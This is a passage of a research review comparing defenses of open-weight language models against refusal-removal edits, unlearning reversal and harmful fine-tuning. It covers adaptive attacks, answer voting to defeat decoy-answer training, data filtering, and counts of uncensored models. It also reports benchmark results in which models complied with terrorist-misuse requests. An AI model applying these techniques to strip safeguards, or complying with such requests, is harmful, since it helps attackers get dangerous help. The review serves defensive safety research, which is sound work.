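Much of the disagreement over ReFAT comes from the choice of attack. Its 4.4% on Llama-3-8B was measured against an attack that removes directions as the model runs. Under the automated weight edit, the same model answered 85.3% of harmful requests, and the undefended model answered 88.7%. Brugere and colleagues used the same search program on Qwen2.5-7B, where ReFAT and the undefended model both had a harm score of 0.847. Both groups therefore found that ReFAT gives almost no protection against this attack.

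The low 4.4% figure also overstates how well ReFAT preserved refusal. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the directions in a related test, the ReFAT model's conversation quality score fell from 7.4 to 2.5 out of 10. A model this degraded can hardly answer anything, harmful or not. The automated search avoids this problem by selecting edits that leave harmless answers mostly unchanged.

On Qwen2.5-7B, ReFAT did worse than no defense, with an average harm of 0.70 compared with 0.50. Harm rose from 0.10 to 0.53 even under prefilling, an attack that doesn't remove a refusal direction. The training may have weakened the model's refusals in general, as further training on harmless data can. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from its published description because its designers had released no code, so errors in the reproduction could also explain the result. They tried 100 combinations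 of settings, and the best of the leading versions still had a composite score of only 0.398.

With circuit breakers, the choice of model matters more. Muhamed and colleagues trained circuit breakers, ReFAT and RepBend on five other models and removed the refusal directions from each. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered.

| Model | No defense | Circuit breakers | ReFAT | RepBend |
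|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 8.4 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 57.6 | 81.0 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 52.9 | 13.3 |

Circuit breakers failed on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in these tests, so the failure that seems surprising in the November data was already present in the September data. Brugere and colleagues found the same pattern with the automated search. Circuit breakers lowered harm from 0.83 to 0.29 on Llama-3.2-1B, but only from 0.85 to 0.83 on Gemma-2-2B and from 0.93 to 0.92 on Qwen3-14B. RepBend, the strongest defense against the automated edit on Llama-3-8B, barely helped on Mistral-7B.

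The model family may matter partly because settings chosen for one model don't suit another. With the default settings, circuit breakers left almost all of Qwen2.5-7B's scores unchanged. Tuning raised the composite from 0.459 to 0.763, but the tuned model still had a harm score of 0.82 under the plain edit, which the tuning trials had not included. If the composite counted only that attack, it would be about 0.16.

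Both groups trained circuit breakers on the same version of Mistral-7B, which helps separate the effect of training from that of the model. The version trained by Muhamed and colleagues wrote well and gave harmful answers to 35.2% of requests after the attack. The one trained by Brugere and colleagues gave almost none, but much of its text was incoherent. The attacks and judges differed, but they cannot explain why only one model wrote fluently before any attack, so the training must have differed in some important way.

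The effect of using a released version of a defense instead of retraining it is harder to judge. Muhamed and colleagues used released versions only on Llama-3-8B and trained their own for the other five models. Neither group reports results for a released version and a retrained one on the same model in the same test, so a difference in results could come from the retraining or from the model.

Ordinary models also give conflicting results when testers change the model, attack or requests. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer open-weight models to see whether refusal was harder to remove from the newer ones. After edits that remove refusal directions, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. After a different kind of edit, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more.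 The newer Gemma seemed more resistant to direction removal only because of one set of malicious-code requests, and it was less resistant on the public test sets. Much of the study rests on single runs, but its results are a good reason not to judge a defense by one model and one set of requests.

### Designers testing their own defenses

Researchers know their own method best and have more reason to make it work. Muhamed and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings for DDO on each model, but usually only three to five for each rival, because one run of a rival takes one to 15 hours and one run of DDO takes two minutes. To check the rivals' settings, they asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to suggest others, and none of its suggestions beat the ones they already had.

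Brugere and colleagues gave five defenses, including INSEP, the same tuning budget of 100 combinations of settings on Qwen2.5-7B. They left out LAT and Booster because of training problems. ART's best composite score rose to 0.730 and AMRA's to 0.743, so AMRA's poor result with default settings was partly due to a lack of tuning. None of the other defenses reached the 0.865 that INSEP had scored without tuning. The search did not reliably improve INSEP, since one of the three versions it selected scored 0.949 but the other two scored below the default. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

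Truong's own tests had already shown that stronger protection from AMRA came with a greater loss of ability, so poor reproduction is not the only cause of its problems. In the tests by Brugere and colleagues, 98.5% of AMRA's responses on Llama-3.2-1B were coherent, but its average harm was 0.39. On Gemma-2-2B, its harm was below 0.01, but only 18.6% of its responses were coherent.

The choice of attacks could also favor INSEP, which trains the model to refuse after a compliant opening like the ones prefilling supplies. Without prefilling, INSEP still has the highest average composite, at 0.789 compared with 0.540 for ART, the next best, although ART moves slightly ahead on Mistral-7B, by 0.621 to 0.615. Adding the same training to ReFAT on Qwen2.5-7B reduced harm under prefilling from 0.53 to 0.20, so this part of INSEP could be added to other defenses.

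INSEP may have had another advantage, because the attackers measured the refusal direction with requests that came largely from INSEP's training collections. The separate test with a different collection reduces this concern, but it covered only Llama-3.2-1B.

Published comparisons also lag behind new defenses. In *Bait-and-Recover*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2026) plant a false signal in a layer where an attacker is likely to measure, then correct it in the next layer. They report that the lowest refusal rate an automated edit search could reach, averaged over four Qwen and Gemma models, was 16.25% without the defense and 71.75% with it. Neither comparison includes this method, so its ranking is unknown.

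### Attackers who adapt

*Fool's Gold* points out that durability tests can mislead unless testers develop the attack from scratch against the defended model. Muhamed and colleagues did this on Llama-3-8B by repeating the measurement and removal for up to eight rounds. The attacker can stop after any round, so the defense's worst round matters most. Quality scores come from a standard conversation test marked out of 10.

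| Defense | Success in first round | Success in worst round | Quality before attack | Quality in worst round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| RepBend | 4% | 58% | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| ReFAT | 3% | 60% | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| DDO | 0% | 65% | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% | 7.7 | 7.1 |

Defenses that let through fewer than 5% of requests in the first round let through more than half in the worst round. They still protect mainly by lowering the quality of what the attacker gets. The loss is small with circuit breakers and moderate with RepBend and DDO. It is largest with ReFAT, but ReFAT's quality had already collapsed in the first round.

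These figures come from a single judge, so differences of a few points may mean little. That judge rated 32% of the circuit-breaker model's answers as harmful even before the attack, compared with an average of 11.3% across three judges in the main comparison. The DDO model in this test also differs from the one with a success rate of 1.8%. It has more varied decoys to protect against an attacker who removes several directions. A separately tuned version reached 75%.

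The ordinary DDO model has a similar weakness. When the attacker removed many directions at once, the attack success rate rose to 79%, compared with 80% for the undefended model. With half as many directions removed, the rate was 39%, although it was only 5% for a similar DDO model in another experiment in the same paper. The paper doesn't explain the difference. DDO held up better when attackers tried to find its decoys and switch them off, which raised the success rate to 17% at most.

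INSEP has not been tested this way, or against an attacker who optimizes a new direction on the defended model, so its worst-attack score of 0.741 cannot be compared with the success rates of 58% to 75% for the other defenses. In the closest test, an attacker searched several positions in the prompt on Llama-3.2-1B and raised INSEP's worst harm to 0.33, compared with 0.54 for ART and 0.78 for circuit breakers. INSEP still did best, but 0.33 was more than twice its worst harm on that model in the main comparison.

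Fine-tuning is a more serious gap. Muhamed and colleagues exclude it, and Brugere and colleagues ran only a small check on Llama-3.2-1B. After 100 steps of training on harmful data, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.727, INSEP 0.717 and the other defenses between 0.705 and 0.790. Booster, which was designed to resist this attack, scored 0.759. Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main comparison because it did not distinguish between the defenses. The result is still important to a publisher, because an attacker who has harmful answers and can train the model gets past all seven defenses.

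## Defenses that do not rely on refusal surviving: missing knowledge and false answers

An attacker who removes a model's refusals still gets only what the model is able to write. Some defenses are therefore designed on the assumption that refusal will fail, and they limit what the attacker can get from the model. One approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. Another, a Microsoft method called Fool's Gold, trains the model to give wrong answers once someone has removed its refusals.

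### Filtering the pre-training data

A model learns most of its facts in pre-training, so the most direct way to keep knowledge of a subject out of it is to remove the relevant documents beforehand. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). They trained one model on unfiltered data and removed documents connected with biological weapons from the data for the others.

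Their filter can work in two stages. First, it flags documents that contain at least two terms from a technical word list, and the rest go straight into the training set. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and keep harmless ones, such as an ordinary biology text that mentions pathogens. For the main pre-training data, the researchers used only the word list, which removed 8.4% of documents. They added the classifier in a weaker version of the filter for the higher-quality text used at the end of training, where it cut the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

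The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of these right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing in that format. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions, as intended, though models with circuit breakers did worse still. Filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

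O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out, which took about 10,000 steps and 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models resisted this attack best, and far better than the models with circuit breakers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models, as one would expect if they had nothing to recover.

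### Why an edit cannot supply missing facts

The requests used for a data-free edit contain no answers, so the edit can't add facts that the original weights lack. A filtered model could still lose its refusal and try to answer, but it would have few facts to use.

A model that lacks the relevant knowledge can still give fluent but false answers. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from pre-training as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When asked a medical question, one of their models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

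O'Brien and colleagues did not test the edit, because their models had no chat training and so no trained refusals to remove. The closest test was an attack that optimized disturbances to the models' activations. It was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not in the harder format, and the researchers suspect that it taught the models to guess better. The main reason to expect the defense to withstand the edit is therefore the argument that an edit made without data cannot add knowledge the model lacks, which seems sound as long as the knowledge is really missing.

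Filters miss some of the material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some French from occasional phrases in English documents. A capable model might also work out some missing facts from ordinary science.

### Unlearning: hidden knowledge can come back

Pre-training a large model again is expensive, so many researchers have tried to remove knowledge afterwards, which they call unlearning. A prominent method from 2024 is RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. It fine-tunes the model with two losses, measured on the activations in one layer:

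loss on dangerous text = ‖a′ − c·u‖²

loss on other text = ‖a′ − a‖²

Here a is the original model's activation, a′ is the new model's, u is a random direction of length 1, and c scales u. The first loss pushes the activations on dangerous text toward one large, meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations on other text close to the original model's. An RMU model usually responds to a dangerous question with gibberish.

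RMU's weakness is that the direction u stays the same throughout training. In a 2024 research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai showed that they could estimate this direction and remove it, much as an attacker removes refusal. The model became coherent again and regained about 71% of the biology score it had lost and about 45% of the lost cybersecurity score. It still gave false answers, for example a fluent but wrong sentence about drug resistance in influenza. They also needed the original model to find the direction.

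Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered more by removing a separate direction at each layer. RMU had lowered the model's accuracy on the dangerous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above guessing. Removing the directions brought it back to 64.7%, and fine-tuning on just ten examples unrelated to the dangerous questions brought it to 61.6%. Another unlearning method, NPO, was more resistant to the removal of directions, which brought accuracy to only 45.1%, but NPO had also reduced the model's general knowledge more.

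A data-free edit can therefore recover dangerous knowledge as well as remove refusal, if the defense only blocks access to knowledge that is still in the weights. TAR's knowledge version may avoid this weakness because its random vectors change.

Other tests of unlearning trained the models further. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training on a small amount of loosely related public text, such as medical articles, could reverse unlearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a modest attack on unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the dangerous questions, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other unlearned models regained little, mostly because unlearning had already ruined their general behavior.

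Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, object that some tests of this kind put substantial new information into the model. A high score afterwards may then reflect information added by the test rather than knowledge that remained after unlearning. This is a fair objection to training on text about the forgotten subject, but it applies much less to the results of Łucki and colleagues, because removing a direction adds no facts and training on ten unrelated examples adds hardly any.

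Newer unlearning methods may do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two versions of an unlearning method that had nearly the same accuracy before an attack. The version with an added component called MCU consistently recovered less afterwards. The method still has to suppress knowledge that the model has learned, whereas filtering keeps the model from learning it.

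### Finer filters and suppression during pre-training

Removing whole documents wastes useful text and misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained a classifier to label medical tokens, then hid those tokens from the model during pre-training. They tested models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

The effect grew with model size. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical fine-tuning text as an RMU model did, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

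Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that the token-filtered model can learn to refuse without understanding medicine because it only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. A publisher can therefore use both token filtering and refusal training, so that someone who removes the refusal still has a model that lacks the medical knowledge.

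Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained the model against the documents the filter had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one that makes the model worse at predicting medical text. These steps continue throughout pre-training, so the model keeps learning everything else while they suppress its medical knowledge.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker needed to lower each model's prediction error on medical articles to that of an unfiltered model. The researchers applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered data.

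| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | Document filtering and DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, DETER raised the number of tokens an attacker needed about 20-fold over document filtering alone. But the attacker eventually overcame every method, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's pre-training data. DETER also somewhat damaged the model's knowledge of biology, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep, although less than token filtering or RMU did at that size.

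These numbers are much smaller than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, but the two tests measure different things. A model can lower its average prediction error on medical articles partly by learning their vocabulary and style, while the earlier test required specific facts. The models also differed in size and subject. Neither result shows how many documents someone would need to turn a filtered frontier model into a useful assistant for making a weapon.

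There is little public evidence of how well commercial developers filter pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned removing harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters aimed at individual harms to future work.

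*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) criticizes filtering. It argues that dangerous and harmless knowledge share too many concepts to separate cleanly, and that an unlearned model's wrong answers may still contain usable information. It proposes adding a special marker to dangerous sentences in training, so that the model learns to give the dangerous answer when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent. This may produce more precise refusals, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights, which gives up the main advantage of filtering for a model that anyone can edit.

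### Attackers who bring their own information

Filtering makes harmful data necessary again, because someone who wants a missing fact has to teach it to the model or put it in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to teaching a model the missing knowledge would be getting good data. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand at little extra cost, but suitable text is harder to obtain. The attack on the filtered models used 24,453 documents on dangerous biology, and the makers of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. Truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble than these fairly harmless substitutes. It is unknown how much of it an attack would need.

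Putting the information in the prompt is easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model largely prevented it from answering this way, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract.

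A model with a search tool can find such text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a single fact in a single abstract, but less so for a task that requires finding, comparing and combining many papers, which a capable model may do much faster than a novice. Filtering therefore seems most useful for knowledge that is hard to find or that only experts write about.

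### Safer habits under the edit

Some developers also change pre-training to make a model behave more safely, which is different from withholding knowledge. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether such training survives the removal of a direction. They used versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that other researchers had trained with different combinations of these ingredients:

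- text that a classifier had rated safe
- unsafe text rewritten as educational or cautionary material
- tags that mark text as harmful or safe
- conversations in which the model refuses

Four other open-weight models brought the total to ten. Each was tested with and without the edit on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The edit changed the activations as the model ran but not the stored weights. ChatGPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

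The version with all four ingredients kept most of its refusals. The version with only safe text and rewritten text refused harmful requests most often before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding either tags or refusal conversations made that version more resistant. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a mixture of signals spreads safety more widely through the model, which fits the evidence that narrow refusal training is easy to undo.

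However, the attack may have been weak. Qwen3 lost no refusals in this study, whereas Muhamed and colleagues got Qwen3-8B to answer 90.7% of harmful requests after removing its refusal directions. The method described in the paper could explain why the results differ. It subtracts each group's average activation before looking for the direction with the most variation, which removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages that the usual edit relies on. If the software follows this description, the researchers may often have removed a different direction from the one a competent attacker would choose.

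The study counted only refusals, so even a stronger attack would not show what these models have learned. A model trained on rewritten accounts of dangerous topics may have learned a good deal about them and still refuse to discuss them. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the same safety-pretraining project and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better. Examples in the prompt could also get past their safeguards.

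To reconcile this with their own results, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge and tendencies. A specific scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, so removing them can keep a model from learning it. A tendency to be rude or to comply with a harmful request doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. Removing toxic examples can even make the model worse at recognizing toxicity. The distinction is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering protects against some dangers and not others.

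### Fool's Gold: wrong answers after the edit

Filtering can't help a developer whose model has already finished pre-training. *Fool's Gold*, an August 2026 paper by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, describes a defense for such a model before its first release. The defense leaves the dangerous knowledge in place and assumes that the attacker will remove refusal. Once refusal is gone, the defended model gives answers that look competent, but many contain an error that would make the procedure fail.

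The developer first edits a copy of the original model to remove its refusals, then collects that copy's answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests. The edited copy turns each answer into a decoy by changing one critical detail, such as a quantity, a temperature or the order of two steps. Everything else should stay the same, with no warnings or hesitation that would reveal the change.

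The first stage of training minimizes:

L(θ) = L_decoy(P(θ)) + L_refuse(θ) + 2 · L_KL(θ)

As before, θ is the weights the developer will release, and P(θ) is those weights after a projection. L_decoy is low when the edited model gives the decoy answers. L_refuse is low when the unedited model gives its original refusals, and L_KL is low when its answers to harmless requests stay close to the original model's. DDO also simulates the edit during training, but it does so to keep the model refusing.

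In the second stage, the developer edits the current version of the model, samples 16 answers to each training request and has another model judge them. Preference training then favors the fatally flawed answers over the usable ones. Both stages were necessary. When Russinovich skipped the first stage, only 4.7% of answers had fatal flaws, below the 20% minimum for that test.

In a separate experiment, Russinovich tested whether training can tie a behavior to the edited state by teaching Qwen3-14B to begin its answers with a harmless marker. In one version, the model learned the marker while a simulated edit was in place. Over three training runs and 101 new prompts per run, its average probability of beginning with the marker was 0.55% before a real edit and 99.98% afterwards. With ordinary training, the probability fell from 78.31% before the edit to 0.14% after it. So the edit can trigger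 a behavior that almost never appears in normal use. However, the marker was a fixed phrase, and learning to give convincing wrong answers is much harder.

The main experiments covered eight models. To pass, a model had to give fatally flawed answers at least 40% of the time after an edit. Without the edit, it had to keep refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and solving arithmetic problems about as well as before. The table shows how often edited models gave fatally flawed answers to dangerous requests not used in training.

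| Model | Edited, no defense | Edited, Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2 | 72.6 |
| gemma-4-31B | 1.8 | 85.7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8 | 51.1 |

Seven of the eight models passed, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers, and Qwen3.5-9B failed. Two of the seven, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B, narrowly met the limit on declining harmless requests, and their true rates could be above it. Many of gpt-oss-20b's answers already had fatal flaws without the defense, so the defense accounts for a much smaller part of its 72.6% fatal-flaw rate than of gemma-4-31B's 85.7%.

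The effect sizes in the table are also less certain than they look, because GPT-4.1 judged the answers. An expert checked 140 answers without seeing GPT-4.1's verdicts. The expert confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws they could assess, but also found fatal flaws in about 40% of the assessable answers that GPT-4.1 had passed. Many of these answers came from undefended models, so correcting for the judge's errors roughly halves the improvement, though it remains positive for all the models in the audit.

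StrongREJECT, the usual measure of an attack, misses this protection. It doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so confident decoys score well. On one set of dangerous requests, the edited Qwen3-14B averaged 0.74 with the defense and 0.79 without it. Among the answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% had fatal flaws with the defense, compared with 38% without it. Testers therefore have to check whether answers are correct, which takes expertise and exposes them to dangerous material.

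### How attackers can recover correct answers

An attacker can ask the same question many times and take the most common answer. Suppose the correct temperature appears in 30% of the answers and the other 70% are spread over ten wrong values. The attacker would then get the correct temperature. But if half the answers give the same wrong temperature, the attacker gets that one instead. Fool's Gold therefore trains the model to repeat the same error whenever a request is repeated.

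Russinovich tested such votes with 64 answers to each of 24 requests, using another model to extract and group the details. Voting produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The defense therefore does little to stop a patient attacker on Qwen3.5-27B, even though half of the model's individual answers are fatally flawed. The exact rates are uncertain because the test used so few requests that 8.3% is only two procedures.

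An attacker who can check details does better. On Qwen3-14B, one who could confirm whether a proposed value was correct, but couldn't supply new values, would get a complete procedure for 41.7% of the requests. Checking can't recover everything, because 20 of the 100 critical details never appeared correctly in any of the 64 answers.

Further training can weaken the defense, depending on what the training data contains. Training on harmless examples lowered the rate of fatal flaws in Qwen3-14B's answers from 83% to 42%, but the answers became vaguer rather than more accurate. The share of critical details that the model got right stayed at about 16%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance left most answers fatally flawed, because the reward did not depend on whether they were true.

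Harmful answers worked much better. Russinovich fine-tuned the edited Qwen3-14B on 100 unchecked answers from a public edited model of another family. Fatal flaws fell to 29.5%, and the share of correct details rose to 38%, compared with 53% for an edited model that never had the defense. When the training answers were deliberately false, the model did not recover at all. Recovery depended on correct information, which an attacker can get as long as undefended models with similar knowledge are public.

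Fool's Gold does not help if an undefended copy of the model is already public, because an attacker can edit that copy instead. Russinovich therefore proposes it only for first releases, and used public models in the experiments as substitutes for unreleased ones. The paper's claims also exclude attackers who have verified dangerous information of their own, since they already have what the defense is meant to withhold. Fool's Gold also does not stop someone who uses prompts to jailbreak the unedited model. When jailbreaks succeeded against the defended model, the answers had fatal flaws about 19% of the time, roughly the same as without the defense.

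### False answers and legitimate users

Someone who uses an edited model may not have edited it, and may be a researcher with no interest in weapons. The original model's documentation could warn users that edited copies may give false answers, but anyone who republishes an edited copy can leave the warning out.

Some of the errors also appear in answers to harmless requests. After the edit, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave the correct value for harmless laboratory protocols 9.8 percentage points less often than without the defense. Across the seven models tested, the average drop was 2.9 points. Even before any edit, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong values about 5 points more often than the original. The defense could therefore mislead a scientist who uses the released model without editing it.

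A procedure that fails can also be more dangerous than the correct one. Changing a quantity or a temperature might cause an explosion or release a poisonous gas, which could hurt neighbors as well as the person following the instructions. In an audit of 448 outputs, 6.9% of those from defended models had the potential to increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. *Fool's Gold* does not claim to have solved this problem, and Russinovich has not released any of the defended models. A developer who wanted to release one would need experts to check that the decoys fail safely. The second stage of training makes checking harder because the model learns to invent errors that nobody wrote or reviewed.

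## Observations of released models: how common edited models are and who uses them

People have published thousands of open-weight models that no longer refuse. Nearly all the available counts come from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download altered models. Researchers usually call these models "uncensored", whether they were fine-tuned or edited without data, so counts of uncensored models include both kinds.

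### How many there are

Three groups have systematically searched Hugging Face for uncensored models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from a small set of known uncensored models and used machine learning to find others among more than 700,000 language models. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also counted them on a large scale. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), working for the security company 10a Labs, searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. They also went through the accounts of 15 prolific uploaders and used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates.

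Others have counted models by their labels. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives the number of models listed as abliterated. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news story, repeats a count by the publication Transformer. Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, a French web consultant's article, gives the number of models with "abliterated" in their names.

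| Count | Date | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To March 2025 | Uncensored models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Published October 2025 | Models with altered safety behavior | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to early March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
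| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| 何 | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated or uncensored, or with the name of an editing tool | Over 6,500 |
| Guézennec | September 2026 | Models with "abliterated" in the name | 8,159 |

These figures do not establish a trend. Lin and colleagues found 872 new uncensored models in March 2025, while Garcia and colleagues report a peak of 879 to 1,077 a month in early 2026, after what they describe as a surge. The two groups probably used different criteria for which models to count. Garcia and colleagues also counted pages on the site, not distinct sets of weights, and nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand. Still, every total is in the thousands. That is a small share of the site, since AI Forensics put the total at over 2.9 million models in July 2026, of which the 6,500 tagged models were about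 0.2%.

The growth of data-free edits is better documented. Until late 2025, making one required a working knowledge of a model's internals. Then a free program reduced the job to a single command. Garcia and colleagues found that the number of new original uncensored models rose from about 89 per month before the program appeared to about 338 per month afterwards, and that 54% of new originals in early 2026 were made with it. NPR cites similar findings from NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security: abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways. The most common way to make such a model is now an attack that TAR and SEAM leave out of their training.

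According to *Fool's Gold*, edited versions of essentially every popular model appear within days of its release. Garcia and colleagues recorded when each model went online but did not report how long this was after the original's release, so there is no typical delay to compare with this claim.

Most of the activity involves fairly small models. About 41% of the repositories Garcia and colleagues identified hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good home computer. But size alone is not much protection. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) found that most refusal could be removed from a 320-billion-parameter model, and that the remaining refusal was concentrated in a few content categories.

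### Downloads and applications

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per uncensored model, which would make about 179 million in all. The average is not representative of a typical model, because downloads are concentrated in a few. The tenth most downloaded model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten together had at least 14% of the total. Sokhansanj likewise found that the top 5% of providers accounted for over 60% of downloads.

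Download counts are also a poor measure of use, let alone misuse. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, including those from automated software, so a company that reloads a model every time it starts a server can add thousands of downloads. The counts can also be too low, because one person can download a model once and share it with a whole forum. They don't distinguish downloads by a bank's security team from downloads by a fraudster.

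Garcia and colleagues looked for evidence closer to actual use in software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools 16% each. The researchers classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or similar purposes. They called the rest ambiguous.

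The 25% figure describes what programmers built, so it doesn't show that a quarter of users are malicious. The applications averaged about seven GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks), so many may have had hardly any users. New applications became more frequent in mid-2025, before the one-command editing program existed. Garcia and colleagues link the rise to Ollama, a service that made it much easier to install and run models. If they are right, the difficulty of installing and running these models has limited their use more than the difficulty of removing refusal has.

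Direct evidence of misuse is anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for attacking a building. It also describes a cybercrime forum user who recommended an editing program to someone planning scam calls. Neither account shows that the model's help was useful or that anyone acted on it.

### A test with terrorist requests

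In July 2026, the counterterrorism organization Tech Against Terrorism published the first results of a benchmark on terrorist misuse. Its testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, made by companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The requests covered 26 kinds of misuse. Testers made each request once, without jailbreaks or follow-up. Some versions stated a harmful purpose, some gave no purpose, and some claimed to come from a researcher.

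The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered. About a third of all responses gave help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

Two of the 27 models were edited versions that other people had made from open-weight models and posted on public sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The effect of the editing is unclear because the models gave only about 90 responses each on average, and the published account doesn't include the rates for the unedited versions.

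The other results suggest that refusal was unreliable even in unedited models. Fifteen of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Only two models were edited, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their safety training. The two safest models were Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, so not all the open models did badly.

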